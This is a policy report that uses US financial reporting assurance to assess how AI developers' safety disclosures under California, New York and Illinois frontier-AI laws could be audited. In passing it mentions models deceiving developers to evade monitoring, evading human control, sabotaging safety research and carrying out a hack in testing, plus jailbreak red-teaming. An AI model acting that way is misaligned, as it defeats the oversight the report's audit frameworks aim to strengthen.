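# Financial reporting assurance as a model for verifying AI safety disclosures

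## How company accounts are checked, and what AI developers must disclose

Financial reporting assurance is the system that lets investors rely on company accounts they cannot check themselves. In the United States it consists of written accounting standards, procedures inside the company, signatures by its executives, an independent audit, a body that inspects the auditors, and a duty to correct published errors. Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, now publish documents with a similar purpose, which describe the catastrophic risks their models might pose and what the company does about them. State laws have begun to require these documents, but mostly do not yet require anyone outside the company to check them. Some legislators, agencies and accounting firms have looked to financial audits as a model for such checks.

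### One revenue figure, from contract to correction

The example developer is an invented company that earns more than $500 million and releases 40 new or substantially changed frontier models each year. On October 1, a customer pays it $1.2 million for twelve months of access to its models. When the company closes its books on December 31, it must determine how much of that payment is this year's revenue.

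Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US rules for what accounts must show and how to measure it, give one answer. A company books this kind of revenue as it delivers the service, so it counts three of the twelve months, or $300,000. The other $900,000 goes on the balance sheet as a liability, because the company still owes nine months of access. A private non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes these rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, recognizes them as authoritative but keeps the power to set its own, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter in an AI accountability report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The rule provides a standard for judging a reported figure wrong. Without it, a finance director could defend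 $1.2 million about as well as $300,000.

The company then applies internal controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or detect errors. One employee enters the contract, and another checks the entry against the signed agreement and the date access began before the figure reaches the ledger. This check catches errors before anyone outside the company sees them and leaves a record for the auditor.

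The chief executive and the chief financial officer then sign a certification, published with the annual report, that to their knowledge the report contains no materially untrue statement. They also accept responsibility for the controls. Signing gives both officers a personal reason to ask for more evidence about the $300,000, though the certification itself adds none.

An outside audit firm draws a sample of contracts, reads the terms, checks when access started, traces payments to the bank and recomputes the split of revenue between this year and next. It gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under GAAP. The audit adds evidence that someone other than the company has gathered and judged.

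An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable reader's decision. If the example developer wrongly booked the full $1.2 million, it would overstate its $500 million revenue by $900,000, or less than 0.2%, and few investors would care. But they would care very much if it made the same mistake on every annual contract, so an auditor who finds one such error has to ask how it happened and how many others there are.

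The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies. Its inspectors can open the file on this audit and check whether the evidence on revenue supported the opinion, so careless auditors risk discipline. If a material error is published, the company must tell investors to stop relying on the old accounts and must publish corrected ones, known as a restatement. This usually also leads people to look for the control that failed.

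The AI proposals use two terms from financial auditing, attestation and assurance. Attestation is an engagement in which an independent practitioner reports on a claim made by someone else. Assurance is the level of confidence the practitioner states in that claim. "Reasonable" assurance is high but not absolute, and it supports a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. "Limited" assurance takes less work, mostly questions to management and comparisons between figures, and the practitioner states only that they found nothing to suggest that the accounts need material changes. A US public company's auditor gives reasonable assurance on the annual accounts and carries out only a limited review of the quarterly ones. In both cases, management has to make a claim before the auditor can report on it. NTIA likewise describes financial audits as reviews of what management has certified about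 its controls and reported figures.

### How the US chain took its present form

Congress and the accounting profession built this system over about seventy years, mostly after disasters. The accounting firm PwC called it "a child of crisis" in a comment that NTIA cites. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company to disclose its finances, in accounts certified by an independent accountant, before it sells securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required companies to keep reporting after the sale. The SEC has treated the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules as authoritative since 1973. Auditors, however, still largely regulated themselves. The profession wrote its own auditing standards, with firms reviewing one another's work in later decades.

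That arrangement ended with Enron, a Houston energy company that used partnerships it controlled to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it restated more than four years of earnings, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had approved the accounts, and its staff had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

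Ten days after the jury's verdict, the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, announced that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as long-term investments. This spread the costs over future years and turned losses into reported profits. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries.

Both companies had accounting rules to follow and a famous auditor, so more disclosure of the same sort would not have helped much. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002, dealt mainly with the people who check the accounts. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports, management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and auditors to attest to that assessment. It also set up the PCAOB, which took over the job of supervising auditors from the profession.

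### What frontier developers must publish or file

California was the first state to legislate. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments became law on March 27, 2026, and brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act). GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated.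 The statutes support that reading, since long passages match almost word for word.

The laws cover the same companies. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition excludes harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, because the model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or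 theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model: training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Large frontier developer: annual revenue | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
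| Safety framework due from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency reports due from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports due from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time allowed for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives different figures for New York, a $100 million compute-cost test and a threshold of 100 people harmed, but neither appears in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework requirement to 2028 but sets no separate date for transparency or incident reports, so those requirements begin with the act itself. For one year, large developers in Illinois must summarize risk assessments made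 under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice they will have written one for California.

The central document is the framework, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish, carry out and comply with. Among other topics, it must describe how the company sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the model's trained parameters) from theft, and how it handles incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. New York's list is the same but requires a description "in detail", a phrase that does not appear in the California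 and Illinois laws. All three statutes leave it to the developer to set the capability thresholds.

Every frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report with basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to meet its framework. It may include all this in the system card or model card, the technical description that developers commonly publish with a model.

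Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers also file summaries, quarterly by default, of the risks from using their models internally.

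All three states exempt these filings from public-records law, so the public will get anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents instead. California's first summary is due from January 1, 2027, under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with New York's due one year later and Illinois's two years later.

### Why a published statement may still be false

If all 40 of the example developer's releases count as new or substantially modified, it publishes 40 transparency reports a year. Suppose the company states in each one that it assessed the model for catastrophic risk before release, but for two of the models, staff tested an earlier version and the company then trained the model further. All 40 reports would read alike. Identifying the reports for those two models would require the test logs, version records and release dates, but the laws require the company to publish only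 summaries. The company may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, to the extent those same concerns allow.

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the two mistaken reports might well be lawful even though they are false. A deliberate lie would not be protected, but someone would still have to discover it.

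Publication does have value, because employees can compare a public claim with what they have seen, and an attorney general has something to enforce. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, since the state requires disclosure and leaves judgment to the public ("buyer beware"). The comparison is partly fair, but buyers of securities have also had an independent accountant's certificate to read since 1933.

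In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) writes that the law trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. So far, verification is much less developed than disclosure. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and Ziosi concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and from 2028 auditors will check whether developers comply with the state's act and with their own frameworks.

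### Who proposes the comparison with accounting

The idea is older than these laws. In its March 2024 report, NTIA called financial assurance "an obvious referent for AI assurance" and listed suggestions from public comments for possible adoption. Commenters wanted an oversight board for AI auditors, modeled on the PCAOB. They also wanted public companies working on AI to assess their internal controls over AI risk every year, with an auditor attesting to the result, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for accounts. Others asked that auditors disclose their terms of engagement and methods, since "AI audit" can mean many different things, and that a federal regulator oversee AI standards across all sectors. NTIA itself described the financial assurance system as "relatively effective" but acknowledged that it has critics. PwC, which sells audits and so has a commercial interest in the matter, went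 further and recommended financial reporting to policymakers as the "gold standard".

By 2026, legislators were drawing on the comparison with financial auditing. The Illinois Act calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase taken from accounting, and for an assessment of the developer's internal controls. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers, industry leaders and advocates are all calling for independent assessment, and warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Accountants also have to make difficult estimates,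 but they can check the $300,000 against a contract, a calendar and an accounting rule.

Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) raised a more practical objection. It opposed the Illinois bill that June, arguing that no infrastructure exists, in Illinois or anywhere else, to carry out such audits credibly. The history of financial auditing gives this objection some support. When Congress made audited accounts compulsory in 1933, many listed companies were already paying for audits, and an established profession could do the work. Illinois has allowed until January 1, 2028 for comparable auditing capacity to develop.

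## Deciding which safety claims an auditor can test

An auditor can judge whether a claim is right only by comparing it with benchmarks, called criteria. For the $300,000 of revenue in the example developer's accounts, the criteria are GAAP. Professional rules bar auditors from giving an opinion without suitable criteria, so before anyone audits an AI developer's safety report, someone has to work out what the auditor would measure each claim against.

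### What makes a benchmark usable

The US attestation rules in PCAOB's *AT Section 101* cover subjects beyond accounts, such as the floor area of a building, the workings of a control system and a company's compliance with the law. A practitioner may take the job only if they have reason to believe that suitable criteria exist and that readers can see them. Suitable criteria are relevant to the subject, free from bias, complete enough to include anything that would change the conclusion, and precise enough to allow reasonably consistent measurements. The criteria can be published or set out in the report. If only certain parties can see them, the report may go only to those parties.

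Most of the difficulty with AI claims is measurability, which means that competent people applying the same criterion should ordinarily get materially similar results. The rules allow for professional judgment sometimes producing different results, but if the criteria are too subjective or vague to meet this test, the practitioner should decline the job. An audit firm cannot avoid this by offering limited assurance instead, because that reduces the amount of work but not the need for clear criteria.

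A company may write its own criteria, but the practitioner has to test them against the same four attributes. Criteria that experts develop with public consultation ordinarily count as suitable. More than one set of criteria can be suitable for the same subject. The PCAOB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might define as resolving every complaint to the customer's satisfaction and another as repeat purchases within three months. An auditor could check either, and the same company might do well on one and badly on the other.

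GAAP settles many such choices in advance, including which investments a company can count with its cash. If the example developer keeps some of its money in US Treasury notes, a finance chief who wanted to reassure lenders would count them as cash, since the company could sell them within minutes. Under GAAP, an investment generally counts as a "cash equivalent" only if it had three months or less to run when the company bought it. A note bought ten weeks before maturity therefore qualifies, while a three-year note bought almost three years ago does not, even if both mature on the same day. The cutoff is a little arbitrary, but an auditor needs only the purchase and maturity dates to apply it, and any other auditor would get the same answer.

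Such rules can matter a lot. In 2005 the big audit firms made many companies stop counting auction-rate securities as cash. These were long-term bonds that holders could normally sell at frequent auctions. In February 2008 the auctions failed, and many holders could not get their money out.

### Three claims from one safety report

The example developer's safety report contains these three claims:

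- (a) The release model scored 41% on a 1,200-question biology test, against a danger threshold of 60%.
- (b) All 40 model releases this year passed the required safety review.
- (c) The remaining risk is acceptable.

| Test | (a) 41% on the biology test | (b) All 40 releases passed | (c) Remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Uncertain, since the test may miss the dangerous skill | Good for compliance, weaker for safety | No criterion to assess |
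| Objectivity | Depends on how the developer chose 60% | Developer wrote the review rules | Developer judges its own product |
| Measurability | Good once the scoring rules are fixed | Good if the framework defines a pass | No agreed measure |
| Completeness | Needs model version, attempts, tools and refusals | Needs a full list of releases | No agreed list of what to count |
| Availability | Threshold and scoring rules can be public, questions usually not | Framework is public | No criterion to publish |

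A score of 41% on 1,200 questions means 492 correct answers. An auditor can get the raw answers, grade them again, and confirm that the tested model is the one the company released. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between 41% and 60%.

The scoring rules matter much more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the technical report on a coding model, gives refusal rates from 0.1% to 30% for four models on one biology test. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that it does not mistake a cautious model for an incapable one. Suppose the example developer's model refused 360 of its 1,200 questions, or 30%. It would score 41% if refusals counted as wrong answers, but 71%, well over the threshold, if they counted as successes. The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI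 scored one set of hacking challenges on whether the model succeeded at least once in twelve tries, and another on single tries. Claim (a) is therefore measurable only if the developer states its scoring rules, preferably before it runs the test.

Even a correctly scored test may measure the wrong thing. All the models in OpenAI's comparison scored below the median PhD scientist (42%) on 108 questions about fixing errors in published lab procedures, but they all beat the median specialist (22.1%) on 350 virology questions, which were also about troubleshooting experiments. A developer that published only the lab-procedure result could truthfully say that its model trailed the experts, and an auditor who only regraded the answers would agree. OpenAI published both results and treated the model as high-risk in biology. On hacking, it wrote that strong results on all three of its tests were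 "necessary but not sufficient" to show its "High" level of capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule the capability out.

Availability is also a problem, because OpenAI has never published the question set it built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI says this keeps the set uncontaminated, meaning that models have not seen the answers in training. Readers can still interpret a score if they know the threshold, the scoring rules and roughly what the questions cover. But an auditor might decide that the questions themselves are part of the criteria. The report could then go only to people allowed to see the questions, which would be hard to reconcile with Illinois's requirement to publish audit reports.

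For claim (b), the auditor would start with the number 40. The Illinois General Assembly lets developers decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report, and requires only that they describe how they decide. The auditor can compare the developer's list with its deployment records, but the developer has partly chosen what belongs on the list.

The meaning of "passed" also depends on the framework, because staff tested two of the 40 models only in an earlier version. All 40 may have passed if the framework requires a review before release, but only 38 did if it requires a review of the exact version released. An auditor can check either claim, provided the framework makes clear which one applies.

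Claim (c) has a close counterpart in the same OpenAI document. The company considered the risk that users would discover new universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, and judged it "sufficiently minimized". An auditor could confirm many of the facts behind that judgment. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in one of the safeguards and found six complete ones, and the UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. But there is no accepted limit on how many is too many, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence. Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough therefore calls for a different kind of assessment. An auditor could still check a narrower claim, for example that a named committee saw these results and recorded its decision to accept the risk.

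### NetChoice's objection to the Illinois audit

NetChoice, a trade association that lobbies for technology companies, told Illinois legislators on May 26, 2026 that the audit was impossible. "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist," it wrote in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It argued that there was no recognized method for such audits, that there was no system for certifying the auditors, and that key terms were too vague to measure.

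The objection conflates rules for how auditors work with criteria for what they judge. General rules for the work exist, including rules for reporting on compliance with laws, and accountants already use attestation well beyond financial statements. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73% had outside assurance over at least part of it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. NetChoice is right that these rules contain nothing specific to frontier models. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which normally means the rules for auditing financial statements, but the attestation rules would fit better. A May 11 amendment called only for "best practices", with audits from 2027, and a May 19 amendment added the accounting phrase and delayed the audits to 2028.

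Several of NetChoice's complaints about vague terms concern words that are not in the law. NetChoice objected to "child safety risk", "severe emotional distress" and a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable. None of these phrases appears in the enrolled bill, which is the final text that went to the governor, or in the definitions and developer duties in either May amendment. A senator filed the later amendment a week before the testimony. All of the phrases appear in a separate Illinois bill, HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. NetChoice may have been working from that bill or from an older draft with similar wording. Either way, the law does not make auditors decide whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is unreasonable.

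NetChoice quoted other passages correctly. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "no meaningful human oversight" without defining "meaningful". A developer could define the term in its own framework, for example as a person approving every action that affects an outside system, and an auditor could then check the logs for those approvals. The testimony is also right that the Act includes a $3 million penalty, but it applies only to repeat violations.

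The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights responded to the wider argument in July. It called the Illinois audit "relatively modest", since auditors would check whether a developer followed its own published framework and would not have to judge the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The statute mostly supports this reading. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and disclosure, describes material deviations, and assesses internal controls. The attestation rules allow company-written criteria, so a developer's framework can in principle serve as the criteria for the audit.

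This reading is a little too narrow, because the same section of the Act also bans false or misleading statements. An auditor of compliance with the whole section would therefore probably have to examine claim (c), at least to see whether the company had reasonable grounds for it. Assessing internal controls also requires criteria. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, which covers compliance work, a practitioner can examine controls over compliance only where suitable criteria for them exist. The law firm Cooley expects AI audits to go further and include judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work.

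### A framework too vague to break

A developer that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet. Suppose the example developer's framework said: "We conduct safety reviews as appropriate and may consult outside experts." All 40 releases would comply, because almost any conduct would. Now suppose the framework required staff to run the 1,200-question test on the exact version to be released, and a score of 60% or more blocked the release until a named committee approved it in writing. Two of the 40 releases would not comply. The company's conduct is the same in both cases, but the more rigorous framework leads to a worse audit report and perhaps a penalty, since Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

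NYU Stern concedes much of this. It notes that several labs already publish commitments that nobody can meaningfully audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and it wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. Some of the strongest supporters of auditing agree that standards are needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous outside audits with access to confidential information. These audits would both verify developers' claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The proposal makes a "meaningful set" of safety and security standards a condition of the scheme.

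The accounting rules offer a partial remedy. A practitioner who finds a framework too vague is supposed to refuse the engagement, so a developer with a vague framework should get no opinion. In Illinois, a large developer could then face a financial penalty for failing to have an audit performed. But this depends on auditors turning away paying clients, and the Act does not require the auditor to be an accountant bound by those rules. The rules also would not stop a developer from writing a precise but weak framework. If the example developer raised its danger threshold from 60% to 95%, auditors could check compliance just as easily.

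OpenAI has already had a dispute of this kind over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published risk policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards the framework required at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

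An auditor would have had trouble testing this even under OpenAI's interpretation. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. It also published its interpretation in the report that accompanied the model, but an auditor would have wanted the meaning settled beforehand. Nolan reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law, and that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

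Still, the Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published something fairly specific. OpenAI's published framework also gave experts a standard to apply in July 2026, after OpenAI models carried out a hack during a cybersecurity test. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several experts said the models appeared to have reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. In August the company said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was rewriting its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). An auditor covering that year would have to work out which version of the rules applied on each date.

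### Accounts contain estimates too

Accounting relies on judgment, as AI safety does, because company accounts are full of estimates. Under current US rules, a bank that lends $100 million must immediately estimate how much borrowers will fail to repay over the life of the loans. One reasonable set of assumptions might give $2 million and another $3 million. Companies also report some assets at fair value, the price a buyer would pay on the date of the accounts. If nobody trades the asset, the company has to estimate that price with its own model.

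Auditors can give opinions on accounts that contain such figures. They examine the company's data and assumptions, make their own estimate, or look at what happened after the year ended. The attestation rules also allow for a wider range of reasonable answers in forecasts and other "soft information" than in hard data. So uncertainty alone does not prevent an auditor from testing claim (c).

The word "acceptable" in claim (c) does not refer to a defined quantity. GAAP requires the bank to estimate lifetime losses in dollars, and the bank can check its estimates as borrowers default or repay each year. The example developer could replace "acceptable" with a number, say a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, but experience would be a poor check on that number. If the true chance were 5%, the company would still have a 95% chance of a year without a catastrophe. Even a good estimate of the risk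 would not settle how much risk the public should have to tolerate.

History also suggests that audits can begin before a complete rulebook exists. In 1844, Britain's Parliament required many companies to have their balance sheets audited, long before anyone had codified accounting rules. In the United States, the accounting profession and the New York Stock Exchange discussed what auditors should report on in the early 1930s. The profession's committee, under George O. May of Price Waterhouse, proposed letting each company choose its accounting methods within broad limits, as long as it disclosed them and used them consistently. Auditors were soon giving opinions under "accepted principles of accounting", most of which were unwritten. The profession began issuing official bulletins in 1939, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board did not gather the rules into a single code until 2009.

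The early American arrangement looks a lot like the one in Illinois, and it supports NYU Stern's view that practice can develop before standards are complete. But it allowed two similar companies to choose different methods, report different profits and both receive clean opinions, and the profession spent decades narrowing the choices. AI safety testing also doesn't yet have the kind of settled methods that accountants had in the 1930s. They could rely on double-entry bookkeeping, which was already centuries old, and could confirm a bank balance by asking the bank.

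### Reporting findings without an opinion

An agreed-upon procedures engagement is more modest and avoids some of these problems. The practitioner carries out specific steps agreed in advance and reports the findings, with no opinion on what they mean. Each step has to be precise enough for readers to tell what the practitioner did, so "review the safety testing" would be too vague.

For the example developer, the practitioner might list every release in the deployment logs, compare each tested model's identifier with that of the released model, and regrade the biology test under a stated rule for refusals. The practitioner would then report that the identifiers matched for 38 of 40 releases and that the regrading gave 492 correct answers. For claim (c), the practitioner could read the safety committee's minutes and report whether they record a decision to accept the risk. Readers would decide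 whether the two mismatches matter and whether the committee was right.

This kind of report suits a field without agreed criteria for safety, and a developer could commission one today. But whoever chooses the steps can leave out an awkward one. If nobody asks for the identifiers, the practitioner has no reason to report the two mismatches, and a hurried reader may mistake a page of clean findings for an endorsement. The report also wouldn't be enough for Illinois from 2028, because the auditor there must state whether the developer substantially complied.

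## Setting the standards for AI safety disclosures

Two bodies set American accounting rules before today's Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), and both lost the confidence of the people they wrote rules for. Much of the FASB's design responds to those failures. AI has no equivalent body yet, although several organizations have written parts of what one would need.

### Why accounting needed a third rule-maker

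The Committee on Accounting Procedure, a part-time committee of the accountants' national institute, issued the official bulletins that began in 1939. It took up problems one at a time and often left companies a choice of methods. In 1959 the institute replaced it with the Accounting Principles Board, whose members were also unpaid and kept their jobs, mostly at audit firms, so they were writing rules for their own clients. In 1962 the board told companies to spread the benefit of a new tax credit over the life of the equipment they bought. Several of the largest audit firms objected, the SEC said it would accept either method, and in 1964 the board dropped the requirement.

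A committee led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, proposed a small full-time board under a separate foundation, and that board, the FASB, opened in 1973. Its seven members leave their previous jobs and serve five-year terms, which the foundation's trustees can renew once.

The SEC accepted the FASB's rules from the start, but Congress did not set requirements for such a body until 2002. Under section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC may recognize a private body's accounting rules as "generally accepted" if most of its trustees have had no ties to an audit firm for at least two years. The body must also have procedures for changing its rules promptly, by majority vote, as business practices change. In its *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003), the SEC found that the FASB qualified. The SEC expects notice before the FASB's parent foundation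 appoints a board member, though it has rarely refused a FASB rule.

Before Section 109, the foundation relied partly on donations from audit firms and companies, and donors can expect something in return. In early 2001, the trustees of the new international accounting board asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's lead auditor wrote in an email that an Enron executive wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the process. Under Section 109, US public companies now pay the FASB a compulsory annual fee in proportion to their market value. The total cannot exceed the board's recoverable budget expenses, and the SEC reviews it each year.

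### Twelve years for one rule

The revenue rule under which the example developer reports $300,000 this year, not $1.2 million, shows how slowly this process can move. The FASB put revenue on its agenda in 2002 because GAAP had separate rules for software, construction and other industries that could treat similar sales differently. Working with the international board, it published a discussion paper in December 2008 and an exposure draft, which is a full draft rule for public comment, in June 2010. The boards received nearly 1,000 letters and changed so much in response that they issued a second draft for comment in November 2011.

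The FASB issued the final rule in May 2014. Public companies were due to start using it in 2017, but many were not ready, so the board gave them until 2018. Its review of how the rule worked in practice continued until 2024.

At 40 models a year, the example developer would release 480 in the twelve years between agenda and final rule. The FASB has a quicker route for narrow questions. Its Emerging Issues Task Force, a part-time group of auditors, executives and users of accounts, agrees on an answer, which companies can rely on once the board ratifies it. An AI standard-setter would probably need to do most of its work this way.

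### Stock options and bank losses

Congress put pressure on the FASB despite the board's full-time members and careful process. In June 1993 the board proposed that companies count the value of employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies paid many of their staff in options, and under the existing rules they usually recorded no expense for them. The board received more than 1,700 letters, most of them hostile, and employees rallied against the plan in Silicon Valley. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to drop the plan. A later bill would have required an SEC vote on every new FASB rule.

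The board backed down that December. Its 1995 rule encouraged companies to record the expense but let them put the figure in a footnote, and by early 2002 only two companies in the S&P 500, Boeing and Winn-Dixie, were recording it. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chairman at the time, later said that pressing the board to back down was his biggest mistake in office. After Enron and WorldCom, the FASB tried again, and in December 2004 it required companies to record the expense. The House had voted 312 to 111 to restrict the new rule, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

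The second case took three weeks in 2009, during the financial crisis. Banks had complained that fair-value rules forced them to write down mortgage securities to prices that only desperate sellers would accept. On March 12, members of a House subcommittee told the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to act quickly or Congress would. The board proposed changes on March 17, took comments until April 1 and voted on April 2. The changes gave banks more room for judgment in valuing securities when markets were inactive, and let them keep part of the loss on some securities out of reported profit. Banks said this corrected false prices, while investor groups said it hid real losses. Either way, a comment period of about two weeks is very short for a rule of that importance.

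An AI standard-setter would face the same kind of pressure from fewer and richer companies, as the fate of New York's audit requirement suggests.

### A nearer precedent

Sustainability reporting is a closer match for AI safety because it began with voluntary reports, without common measures or a regulator obliged to accept anyone's rules. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a non-profit founded in 2011, set out to choose the environmental and social figures that would matter to investors in each industry. It finished its standards for 77 industries in November 2018. Many companies used them, but the SEC never made them compulsory.

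In November 2021 the foundation behind the international accounting rules created the International Sustainability Standards Board, which soon absorbed SASB. The new board published drafts in March 2022, received more than 1,400 comment letters and issued its first two standards in June 2023. This took under 20 months, but the board was building on SASB's seven years of work and an earlier set of climate disclosure recommendations. It also needed governments to adopt the standards. More than 30 jurisdictions have adopted them or are moving to do so, but the United States is not among them.

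So a newcomer might produce usable AI disclosure standards in about two years if someone has already done the groundwork. Illinois's first audits are meant to begin in 2028, just over a year from now.

### Who is writing AI standards

The federal candidate for setting disclosure standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary standards and cannot punish developers. Its AI unit became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The unit now publishes as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because of President Trump's campaign to rename AI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign.

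The center's work this autumn includes two documents and an evaluation platform. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without authorization during training or testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft issued on November 24 and open for comment until February 22. "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and a biology test such as the example developer's is supposed to indicate this. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST has also launched a platform that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere.

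NIST also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes. The network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), sets out best practice for third-party evaluators and is the first such document its ten members have agreed on.

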